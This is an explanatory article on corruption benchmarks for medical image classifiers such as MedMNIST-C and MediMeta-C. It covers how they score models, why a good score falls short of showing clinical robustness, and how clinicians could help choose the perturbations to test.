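# Corruption benchmark scores as evidence that medical AI is robust in the clinic

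## What a corruption benchmark measures and what clinical robustness means

A corruption benchmark tests how well an AI model performs on damaged inputs. Researchers take images with known correct answers, use software to apply blur, noise or heavy compression to copies of them, and count the model's mistakes on those copies. In medicine, the images are chest X-rays, tissue slides, or photographs of the skin or retina, and the model usually has to sort each one into a class, such as "pneumonia" or "normal". Researchers can damage clinical text in similar ways, but the benchmarks that later ones follow use images.

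People run these tests because real clinical images are often poor. Patients move during scans, air bubbles get trapped on slides, and lighting varies between clinics. Many models learn from carefully curated collections, so a high score on clean test images is little evidence of how they will perform on poor ones. A good score on damaged images seems to provide that evidence. Whether it justifies calling the model robust and expecting it to work well in the clinic depends partly on the word "robust", which has a much narrower meaning in a benchmark's formula than in a hospital.

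### Building the test

A corruption benchmark consists of a labelled test set, a list of corruptions, a scale of strengths, and a rule for turning errors into a score. A corruption is an artificial, non-malicious degradation of an input. (Perturbation is the wider term for any deliberate change to an input to test a model.) In practice, each corruption is a small program, and the benchmark's makers preset its strength at five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). A program that brightens images might multiply the intensity by 1.1 at level 1 and by 1.9 at level 5. The levels have no unit, so level 3 blur and level 3 noise do not necessarily do equal damage to a diagnosis or occur equally often.

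The model then classifies the whole test set again for every corruption at every level. The corruption score is its average performance, or average error, over those runs.

The arithmetic only makes sense if the corruption leaves the correct answer unchanged and still recoverable from the image. Such corruptions are called label-preserving. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, made this an explicit condition for their benchmark of handwritten digits and checked by eye that a person could still read the corrupted ones. A smudged 7 is still readable as a 7, but the sign of disease in a mammogram may be a few bright specks, which enough blur will remove. Once they are gone, a wrong answer no longer counts against the model. Mu and Gilmer also wanted corruptions that lower performance, so they began with 31, tuned the severity to expose weaknesses in current networks, and kept 15. This is a sensible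 way to find faults, but the resulting list is not a sample of the corruptions that cameras actually produce.

### ImageNet-C

The medical benchmarks are modeled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by applying 15 corruptions in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital faults), including snow, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each picture. Researchers should train models on clean images and use the corrupted ones only for testing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich asked anyone who trained on the corruptions to say so.

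Fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of errors across corruptions would mostly reflect the harder ones. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that later designs had long overtaken. They remark that any baseline will do. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9 percent of clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5 percent, and its average score over the 15 corruptions was 76.7.

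ResNet-50's score of 76.7 could mean that it withstands damage better, or only that it is a better classifier overall. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a second measure that subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so that only the extra errors count. On that measure, there was almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged photographs mainly because they were more accurate in general.

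Their formal definition of the thing they wanted to measure goes a little further than the score does. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with correct labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\,\big],$$

the chance that the model still gives the right answer after a corruption $c$ drawn at random. In the definition, the draw approximates how often each corruption occurs in the real world. The published score counts all 15 types equally.

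### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies the design to medical images. It corrupts the test images of 12 datasets from a public collection, each image 224 pixels square. The datasets cover 9 imaging modalities (ways of taking the picture), such as X-ray, ultrasound and microscopy.

Di Salvo and colleagues dropped the weather corruptions and instead chose faults described in the literature on each imaging modality. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation. Tissue slides and blood smears also get stain deposits and air bubbles. Skin photographs get the black corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) leaves, and characters from the camera's overlay. Breast ultrasound gets speckle noise and motion blur. The number of corruptions ranges from 6 for cross-sectional scans of the retina to 15 for skin lesions, counting brightening and darkening separately,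 as the paper does.

Medical datasets are often lopsided, and plain accuracy flatters a model on lopsided data. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95 percent accurate and finds nobody. Balanced accuracy takes the share of correct answers within each class first and then averages over the classes, which gives that program 50 percent. Balanced error, BE, is one minus balanced accuracy. The score for one corruption is

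$$\mathrm{BE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

where $f$ is the model under test, $c$ is the corruption and $s$ is the severity level. The notation is easy to trip over. With both subscripts, $\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f$ is an ordinary balanced error: the error of model $f$ on the test set after corruption $c$ at level $s$. With $c$ alone, $\mathrm{BE}_c^f$ is a ratio to AlexNet. Averaging that ratio over $C_d$, the set of corruptions for dataset $d$, gives the model's overall $\mathrm{BE}^f$ on that dataset.

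The relative balanced error, rBE, subtracts what each network already got wrong on clean images:

$$\mathrm{rBE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f-\mathrm{BE}_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-\mathrm{BE}_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Here $\mathrm{BE}_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the balanced error on the undamaged test set. An invented corruption shows how the two measures behave.

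| Balanced error | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .18 | .20 | .22 | .26 | .32 | .40 | 1.40 |
| AlexNet | .20 | .25 | .30 | .35 | .45 | .65 | 2.00 |

The first score is 1.40 / 2.00 = 0.70. The relative score first subtracts the clean error five times, once per level, which leaves 1.40 − 0.90 = 0.50 for the model and 2.00 − 1.00 = 1.00 for AlexNet. The relative score is therefore 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50. Under this corruption, the model makes 70 percent as many errors as AlexNet, and its error increases half as much from its clean level. Published tables multiply these scores by 100, so they would show 70 and 50.

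Di Salvo and colleagues trained five well-known network designs on the clean images and averaged the results over all 12 datasets. One of the five, ViT-B, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other four are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean (%) | Balanced accuracy, corrupted (%) | BE | rBE |
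|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B | 78.9 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

On clean images, the five models score within about five points of each other. The gap widens on corrupted images, where ViT-B falls from 78.9 to 72.0 and ResNet50 from 75.4 to 56.2. No one could have predicted this from the clean scores, which is the best argument for running a corruption test. ResNet50 also scores well below AlexNet, though it ranks above AlexNet on ImageNet-C, so the ranking from photographs did not carry over to medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect this is due to the size of the training sets, the smallest of which has 546 images.

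VGG16 loses 14.6 points of balanced accuracy and AlexNet loses 15.8, yet VGG16's rBE of 114.0 indicates that it loses more than AlexNet. This is probably because rBE is an average of ratios. Suppose AlexNet loses 1 point under one corruption and 30 under another, while a second model loses 3 and 24. The second model's ratios are 3 and 0.8, which average 1.9, even though it loses 27 points in total and AlexNet loses 31. Corruptions that barely affect AlexNet can therefore dominate the relative score.

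### The error behind the ratio

A score of 0.70 means that a model's average error under the corruptions was 70 percent of AlexNet's. If AlexNet's error was 4 percent, the model's was 2.8 percent. If AlexNet's was 40 percent, as in the invented table, the model's was 28 percent. If AlexNet's was 80 percent, which is no better than guessing on a five-class task, the model's was 56 percent. Dividing by a baseline is a reasonable way to compare networks, but a hospital that knows only the ratio cannot tell which of these error rates its patients face. ViT-B has the best score in the MedMNIST-C table, and its balanced error is 28 percent on damaged images and 21.1 percent on undamaged ones.

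*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced a later benchmark, MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven corruptions to every modality (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation). Each is applied at five levels to five datasets, giving 175 corrupted test sets. MedMNIST-C instead uses modality-specific corruptions, which Imam and colleagues list among its limitations, along with its low resolution. They test vision-language models, which match images to descriptions in words, and divide their errors by those of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose vision-language model, rather than AlexNet's. They also use plain error instead of balanced error. The two benchmarks' scores therefore measure different quantities despite their similar names, and a 70 on one is not equivalent to a 70 on the other.

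CLIP correctly classifies only 17.8 percent of the clean blood-cell images in MediMeta-C. On the corrupted versions, RobustMedCLIP, which Imam and colleagues adapted themselves, has clearly the best score at 70.1, while the other three medical models all score above 100, which is worse than CLIP. Multiplying each of RobustMedCLIP's corruption scores by CLIP's error shows that it still misclassifies about 57 percent of the corrupted images, compared with roughly a fifth of the clean ones.

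The meaning of a change under corruption also depends on the model's task. A diagnostic model should give the same answer when an image is pixelated, but a model that checks image quality should lower its rating. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) had 16 vision-language models rate the quality of MediMeta-C images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6 percent on average, and brightness changes lowered them by only 0.8 percent.

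### Adversarial attacks and real-world shift

Two neighbouring ideas often travel under the same word. An adversarial attack is a change to an input that someone computes in order to make a particular model fail, usually while keeping the change too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in a formula. Where corruption robustness is an average over $C$, adversarial robustness is a minimum,

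$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

in which $\delta$ is the alteration to the image and $b$ is a small limit on its size. It measures the worst that an opponent can do within the limit. A corruption has no opponent, and the same blur program runs on every model.

Training a network to resist attacks does not reliably make it robust to corruptions. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network averaged 91.2 percent accuracy on the corrupted digits, compared with 78.9 to 81.1 percent for the three hardened ones. When the brightness was changed, the ordinary network scored 97.3 percent and one of the hardened ones scored 10.4 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich did find a defence against attacks that also helped with common perturbations of photographs, so the relation varies with the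 method and the data. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack, so a corruption score is not evidence of security.

Real-world shift is a difference between the training data and the clinical data that arises without simulation, such as from a new scanner, another hospital or an older group of patients. The resulting images can still look like simulated corruptions. The strength of a corruption benchmark is that each damaged image has a clean version from the same patient with the same diagnosis, so any change in the model's answer must come from the damage. When a hospital replaces its scanner, there are usually no such pairs, and noise, contrast, staff habits and the mix of patients may all change together.

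The corruptions in medical benchmarks are meant to represent some of the conditions found in clinics. Imam and colleagues say that theirs simulate real-world shifts, and they support this with a plot in which a network's internal representations of clean and corrupted images are separated. The plot shows that the corruptions change the network's representations, but not that they resemble the damage that occurs in clinics. Showing that would require a third group of points, from images that came out badly in a real clinic. Imam and colleagues list real clinical data as future work.

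### Clinical robustness

How much of what doctors and engineers call robustness does a corruption benchmark touch? Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, went through 274 records and sorted the uses of the word into eight concepts:

- input perturbations and alterations
- missing data
- label noise (wrong or uncertain labels in the training data)
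- imbalanced data
- feature extraction and selection
- model specification and learning
- external data and domain shift
- adversarial attacks

Corruption benchmarks fall under what Balendran and colleagues call input perturbations and alterations, such as Gaussian noise, blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. They put changes in CT scanner, radiation dose or type of hospital admission under external data and domain shift. They place attacks in a separate category and regard them as something that developers generate and that does not occur in real clinical settings.

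Input perturbation was the most common of the eight concepts, at 142 of the 526 combinations of specialty, data, model and concept that they extracted, or 27 percent. That share may overstate how common it is, because their search relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", which favour work on input perturbation. The search also ended in March 2023, so it misses later work. Whatever the exact shares, a model can do well on one concept without anyone having examined it on the other seven.

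Standards bodies define robustness more broadly still. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, defines it as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", including hardware failure as well as changes in the data. No test could show that a system does this under all circumstances. A newer ISO/IEC definition says "a variety of circumstances" instead, and NIST, the US standards institute, adopts it in its guidance *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). NIST also expects a robust system to keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings.

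Under both wordings, a system can be robust while performing badly, which matters in medicine. CLIP scores 17.8 percent on clean blood cell images and averages 18.4 percent across the seven corruptions, so it maintains its level of performance while being wrong about four times out of five. The ISO/IEC definition of validation closes this gap, because it requires confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

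Together, these give a workable definition of clinical robustness as maintaining adequate performance for the intended use under the conditions, patients and workflows of real care. Adequate performance is an absolute standard, so a score expressed as a ratio to AlexNet's or CLIP's cannot show whether a model meets it. The intended use determines which errors matter. A tool that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list can tolerate false alarms that a tool for ruling out cancer without a second reader could not. Workflows include the people around the model, who may retake a blurred image before the model receives it.

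Under the ISO/IEC report, an assessment begins, before any testing, with a statement of goals: which properties need to be robust, by which metric, and what result would count as success. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards, describes the report as highly generic and argues that tests, metrics and thresholds should follow the operating conditions. For a model that reads chest X-rays from a bedside machine, that would mean listing which faults such a machine produces, how strong they get, and how many missed cases of pneumonia are tolerable at each strength. Such a list, written for one task before testing begins, is a robustness specification. A corruption benchmark applies the same preselected faults and strengths to every model and hospital, and it sets no limit on missed cases.

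## The argument from a benchmark score to a claim about the clinic

Developers often claim that a model will cope in a hospital because it did well on damaged images, which leaves out most of the argument. Suppose a model that looks for pneumonia on bedside X-rays makes acceptably few errors on a corruption benchmark. To conclude that it is clinically robust, a reader also has to accept five premises.

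1. *Coverage*: the benchmark's perturbations include those that matter in the clinic. This is false if bedside X-rays often come out tilted and the benchmark has no tilted images.
2. *Fidelity*: a simulated degradation affects the model as the real one does. This is false if the model copes with a blur filter but misses pneumonia when a patient moves during the exposure.
3. *Independence*: the model did not earn its score by training on the test's own corruptions or close relatives of them. This is false if the developer ran the same blur program on the training images.
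4. *Weighting*: the benchmark's averaging reflects how often each degradation occurs and how much harm it does. This is false if underexposure is by far the commonest fault at the bedside but counts for a fifteenth of the score.
5. *Completeness*: robustness to degraded inputs is all that clinical robustness requires. This is false if the model fails on perfectly sharp images of patients unlike those it learned from, or if nurses ignore its alerts.

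If a premise is false, the model may still be robust, but the score is no longer a good reason to think so. Some premises are easier to repair than others. A benchmark's makers can add tilted images or change the weights, and a developer can retrain without the blur program. But adding corruptions cannot make the completeness premise true, because the failures it concerns do not come from damaged images.

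A model can lose little performance under corruption and still not make "acceptably few errors", because it was already weak on clean images, as CLIP is on blood cells. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, compared four small networks on seven of the datasets behind MedMNIST-C, with only 50 training images per class. ABMIL kept 96 percent of its clean performance under corruption, while their own network, ZACH-ViT, kept 92 percent. However, ABMIL performed worse than ZACH-ViT on clean images in most of the datasets, and ZACH-ViT still ranked well ahead on corrupted images.

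### The case for corruption benchmarks

The people who build these benchmarks have a good case, partly because every damaged image has a clean version to compare it with. When a model does badly on scans blurred by real movement, the cause is harder to identify. Patients who cannot lie still may be in pain or confused, so the model's errors may come from their illness rather than the blur. Someone also has to establish the right diagnosis for each scan, and the blurred scan may no longer show it.

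If a rare fault spoils one scan in a thousand, a hospital has to go through about 100,000 scans to find a hundred examples, whereas a program can make a hundred almost at once. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) trained two networks to outline brain tumours on MRI scans and tested them under eight corruptions at five severity levels. The whole job took about 50 minutes on a two-core processor.

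It also exposed a failure that would have been easy to miss. The Dice coefficient is 1 when a model's outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. The better network's coefficient was 0.990 on clean scans and 0.986 at the second level of noise, but 0.089 under severe noise. An ordinary network still draws an outline when it fails, without any warning, and a doctor might plan radiotherapy around that outline.

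Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal simulated all 60 brains and left real scans to future work. They set the top of their severity scale to represent damage that is rare in clinics, so the result of 0.089 is less alarming than it looks. The same network's 75.6 percent drop under a contrast change that they rate as moderate is more worrying.

Raza Imam, lead author on the MediMeta-C paper, made the argument publicly in *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where he was a doctoral student. In his example, a slight head movement blurs a retinal scan, and a model mistakes a diseased eye for a healthy one. According to the article, the models' errors more than doubled on average across MediMeta-C and MedMNIST-C, and some of the models that did best on clean images broke down under mild corruption. Imam compares the two benchmarks to a crash test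 and hopes that MediMeta-C will become the "seat-belt test" for clinical AI. He wants vendors to publish robustness scores next to accuracy, and regulators to demand proof that systems work on real hospital data.

Most of Imam's argument is about models that fail. He argues that a model that cannot cope with motion blur or a change in brightness should not diagnose patients, but this does not imply that every model that copes is fit to diagnose them. His demand for proof on real hospital data even implies that a corruption score is not that proof.

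The article's main success is harder to interpret. RobustMedCLIP scores 70 on corrupted blood cells, which is better than the 112 scored by BioMedCLIP, the model that Imam and his coauthors tuned to make it. But accuracy on clean blood cells also rose from 8 to 80 percent, because the tuning used clean images from the same datasets. Much of the better score therefore probably comes from learning to recognise blood cells, rather than from any new resistance to corruption. The tuning follows the benchmark's rules, which tell developers to train on clean images only. This protects independence as long as developers comply.

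### Why failing and passing are not equally informative

Suppose the pneumonia model misses cases under slight blur. If that blur resembles what the bedside machine produces, and a radiologist can still see the pneumonia, then the model has a fault that will affect patients. This conclusion depends only on the fidelity of that one corruption, not on what else the benchmark contains or how it averages the results. If the developer had trained the model on blur, the failure would look even worse.

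A failure under extreme or unrealistic damage is much weaker evidence, especially if the corruption is no longer label-preserving.

Inferring from a pass that a model is clinically robust, on the other hand, requires all five premises. Suppose that 100 of 200 models are clinically robust, and that 95 of those pass the benchmark. Another 60 pass even though they are not robust, because the benchmark does not include the conditions in which they go wrong.

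| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically robust | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not clinically robust | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

Before the test, a hospital choosing a model at random has a 50 percent chance of getting a robust one. If the model passes, the chance rises to 95 out of 155, or 61 percent. If it fails, the chance drops to 5 out of 45, or 11 percent. Suppose only 10 of the unsound models pass a better benchmark. A pass then raises the chance to 95 out of 105, or 90 percent. So the value of a pass depends mostly on how many unsound models pass, and that number is small only if the premises are close to true.

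### Equal on the ordinary test, different under stress

Nobody knows the real number, but there is older evidence that the ordinary test, on held-out data from the same source as the training data, misses a lot, and that one stress test is a poor substitute for another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when someone trains the same model several times. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but may behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary choices determine which of these models training produces, because the data and the design leave it open.

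For their main experiment on photographs, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then tested all 50 copies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity level. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The spread below is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

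| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (%) | Spread | BiT, mean accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |

The copies of ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on clean photographs, but their accuracy varies 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy could not have told which copies were better. This is a strong argument for stress tests. It also means a corruption score applies only to one trained copy of a model, so a vendor who retrains the model needs to run the test again.

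Among copies with the same clean accuracy, performance on one corruption correlated only weakly with performance on another, and all of the confidence intervals included zero. If that holds for medical models, doing well on a few corruptions is weak evidence of doing well on the rest. A good result under blur, for example, could not make up for the lack of a tilt test in the benchmark.

This evidence is limited because it comes from comparing near-identical copies of a network. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks trained on more data tend to do better on many stress tests at once.

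They found similar differences in smaller sets of medical models. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Performance varied more on photographs from a camera type new to the models than on the standard test set, and sample size did not easily explain the difference. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. Among ten versions of a skin-condition model, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. That result was exploratory, and the variation looked systematic only for Fitzpatrick skin type IV.

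D'Amour and colleagues concluded that developers should get better at building tests that represent an application's requirements, which may work better than standardising on particular benchmarks. In practice, this means starting from a robustness specification.

These networks date from 2020, and the amount of variation may well be different in current ones. In later work, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero also trained several copies of each network, using five seeds, and reported the spread. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a later review, reports no consensus on which procedures count as stress tests, so "passed stress testing" means little without a list of the tests.

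### Skin-lesion classifiers that matched dermatologists

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on convolutional networks they had built to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks performed at least as well as dermatologists on benchmark images. The researchers then rotated and flipped the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5 to 22 percent of lesions, depending on the dataset.

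Rotation is very mild damage, since a mole has no right way up and a nurse may hold the camera at any angle. Young and colleagues had also trained the models on the same kinds of changes, yet the models still failed the test. They suggest that training can include only some of the infinitely many ways to turn or brighten a picture. This failure clearly counts against the models, whatever one thinks about the other premises.

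The models' output changed little on average, with a median change of only 1.4 percentage points in the main model's predicted probability of melanoma. But a cut-off turns that probability into a decision, and on one dataset the cut-off was 20.9 percent. A lesion that moves from 20 to 21.4 percent crosses it, and the advice changes from leaving the mole alone to treating it as a possible melanoma. The result can therefore flip for a fair number of patients even when the average change is small.

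The most useful part of the study used real repeat photographs of the same lesion, taken during the same visit to a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. The main model gave inconsistent predictions for 24 of the 79 lesions with repeat photographs (30 percent). The artificial changes produced inconsistent predictions for 16 of the 101 lesions in the same dataset (16 percent). The two groups of lesions are not identical, and repeat photographs can differ in angle and magnification, so this is not a fair comparison of real and simulated damage. Still, someone who had tried only the artificial changes would have seen about half as much inconsistency.

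A model that gave the same answer every time could still have failed in other ways. When the main model was shown two kinds of benign or precancerous growth that were absent from its training data, it was about as confident in calling them melanoma as it was with real melanomas. On the veterans' photographs, its confidence implied an accuracy of 90.7 percent, but its actual accuracy was 77.2 percent. These are failures of completeness, which rotating the images would not have revealed.

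The models could only answer "melanoma" or "mole", the patients were mostly older and white, and Young and colleagues had not prepared the models for any particular clinic. The models' error rates therefore don't estimate those of products on sale in 2026. The study does show that these models were still vulnerable to ordinary variation in how people take pictures, even though they matched dermatologists on benchmark photographs.

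### From tongue photographs to multi-centre use

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in a sentence of *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*. They built a model that detects narrowed heart arteries from photographs of the tongue and face, which practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine examine for signs of illness. They developed it with 737 people at one branch of a Beijing hospital and tested it, without retraining, on 200 people at another branch, half of whom had the disease. They deserve credit for this external test, since three of the six earlier studies in their comparison had none.

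Zhao and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. On the external photographs, the AUC was 0.896. They then changed the brightness and contrast by up to 20 percent each and added slight noise. They report that the AUC stayed between 0.893 and 0.900, and conclude that the model has "stability and generalizability across diverse imaging conditions in multi-center real-world applications".

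The brightness and contrast results look solid, but they are only totals. The published accuracies correspond to 165 correct answers out of 200 on the original photographs, 166 after the brightness change and 165 after the contrast change. These totals do not show whether the model was right about the same people each time, a question prompted by the skin-lesion study. The noise result cannot be checked, because its row in the table contains 0.830 in every column, even the one for the change in AUC. Elsewhere, the paper gives the external AUC as 0.9102, which differs from 0.896 by more than the AUC changed under either brightness or contrast.

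Going from these results to "multi-center real-world applications" takes nearly all of the premises:

- Independence is the least doubtful. Zhao and colleagues describe no training on altered photographs.
- Weighting hardly matters for the figures themselves, which they report separately for each perturbation. It matters for the conclusion, which treats these three changes as the important ones.
- Coverage is weak. The model relies heavily on colour, including how red the tongue is and how blue the face is, but the test has no colour cast such as a warm lamp would produce. It also has no blur and no other camera.
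- Fidelity is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues describe the changes as "jitter", which usually means a different random change for each photograph. A badly set lamp would alter every photograph in a clinic in the same direction.
- Completeness is the weakest, since "multi-center" refers to new places and new patients as well as new lighting.

The external test bears directly on completeness, but it was not demanding. Both branches used the same model of camera in a sealed chamber with fixed lighting, and trained staff retook any photograph that was blurred or obstructed. Zhao and colleagues also measured the colours at the two sites and confirmed that they were close. These controls are good practice for a diagnostic study, but they remove much of the variation that a claim about diverse imaging conditions should cover. Zhao and colleagues list differences in lighting and equipment between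 sites as a remaining limitation.

Moving to the other branch still changed the AUC more than the simulated damage did. The AUC fell by 0.049, from 0.945 at the first branch to 0.896 at the second, whereas the changes in brightness and contrast moved it by 0.003 and 0.004. The confidence intervals for the two branches overlap, so chance may account for part of the drop. But a drop at a new site would not be unusual. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review in which 81 percent of published external validations of radiology algorithms found lower accuracy.

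Zhao and colleagues have good evidence for the narrower claim that, with this camera and protocol, moderate changes in brightness or contrast made little difference to the model's overall performance on these 200 people. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, who tested five kinds of corruption at three levels each, kept closer to their evidence. They called ZACH-ViT a reasonable candidate for further evaluation and pointed out that they had not tested it in clinical use.

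## Expert judgement in choosing the perturbations

Someone who photographs tongues every day might well have suggested adding a warm lamp to the tests of the tongue-photograph model. Coverage depends on many small choices of this kind, and four of them need clinical knowledge:

- which degradations to include
- how strong to make them
- whether the correct diagnosis is still recoverable afterwards
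- when the model should refuse to answer

No single profession has all the knowledge needed to choose the perturbations. With bedside chest X-rays, the radiographers who take the images know that patients slump and the picture comes out tilted. Medical physicists know how much noise a low dose adds. Radiologists can judge whether pneumonia is still visible in the degraded image, and the doctors on the ward have to say whether they would rather have a doubtful answer or a request for a new image.

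### Making the list

The easiest method is to apply one generic list of corruptions to every modality, as MediMeta-C does with its seven. The results are easy to compare across modalities, and the benchmark's makers need little medical knowledge. But a list that suits both tissue slides and retinal scans will leave out artefacts that occur in only one of them, such as a thread lying across a slide.

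MedMNIST-C instead bases its corruptions on faults reported in the literature on each modality. Anyone can check the references, but this method misses faults that nobody thought worth writing about. Hospital staff may deal with a common nuisance every day without ever publishing a paper on it.

The remaining option is to ask the people who make and read the images. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) come close to this in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. Most of them work in pathology departments, and they tested a model for detecting prostate cancer in tissue slides. They reproduced nine artefacts common in routine practice: poor focus, stretched tissue, wrong brightness, wrong contrast, dark spots, stray threads, greasy fingerprints, uneven staining, and stray surface cells that contaminate a biopsy during processing.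 For several of these, they cut examples out of real slides and laid them over the test images.

The model classified every undamaged test image correctly, but a thread lowered its F1 score, which combines missed tumours with false alarms, from 1 to as little as 0.92. A generic list of corruptions would not have revealed this. However, the methods section doesn't explain how the pathologists chose the nine artefacts, so another team could not repeat the choice or find out what they considered and dropped.

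Laboratory technicians, as well as pathologists, can help choose the perturbations. For the test slides in *GrandQC*, a study of quality control in pathology, an experienced technician made real faults by hand, pulling on the tissue to fold it, placing the cover glass badly to trap air, and putting drops of glue on the glass to spoil the focus. Someone who can make these faults deliberately probably also knows how they happen by accident.

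Safety engineers have more systematic ways to draw out such knowledge. In a failure mode and effects analysis, people who know a process go through it step by step and list what can go wrong. They rate each failure for how often it occurs, how severe its consequences are, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a simplified analysis of a clinical workflow that uses an AI system. These are its ratings for three causes of a wrong prediction.

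| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The non-robust model comes out worst mainly because its errors are so hard to notice. But "non-robust model" is a single row, and to choose perturbations, a benchmark's makers would need a row for each fault, such as tilt, movement or underexposure. The third rating, for how hard a fault is to notice, would then be very useful. Staff will usually spot a badly blurred X-ray and take another, so the faults that most need testing may be the ones nobody at the bedside notices. Benchmarks that choose corruptions by how much they reduce a network's accuracy have no equivalent of this rating.

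Full hazard analyses are easier to find for whole clinical systems than for image corruptions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* is a case study that applies a method called AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis treatment. AMLAS links each hazard in the wider system to a safety requirement that the machine-learning part must meet. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes earlier teams that derived such requirements from a hazard and operability analysis, in which a group works through a system and asks how each step could deviate from its intended purpose. The same approach would give a benchmark's makers a written clinical reason for every corruption they include, although neither paper tests corruptions itself.

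A Delphi study combines many opinions. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, which uses one to settle a checklist for authors, defines the modified version as a staged consultation of a group by surveys, questionnaires or interviews to reach consensus. For the pneumonia model, radiographers at twenty hospitals could name faults in the first round, rate them in the second, and revise their ratings in the third after seeing everyone else's. This would take months, but the resulting list would be less likely to reflect one department's practices and equipment.

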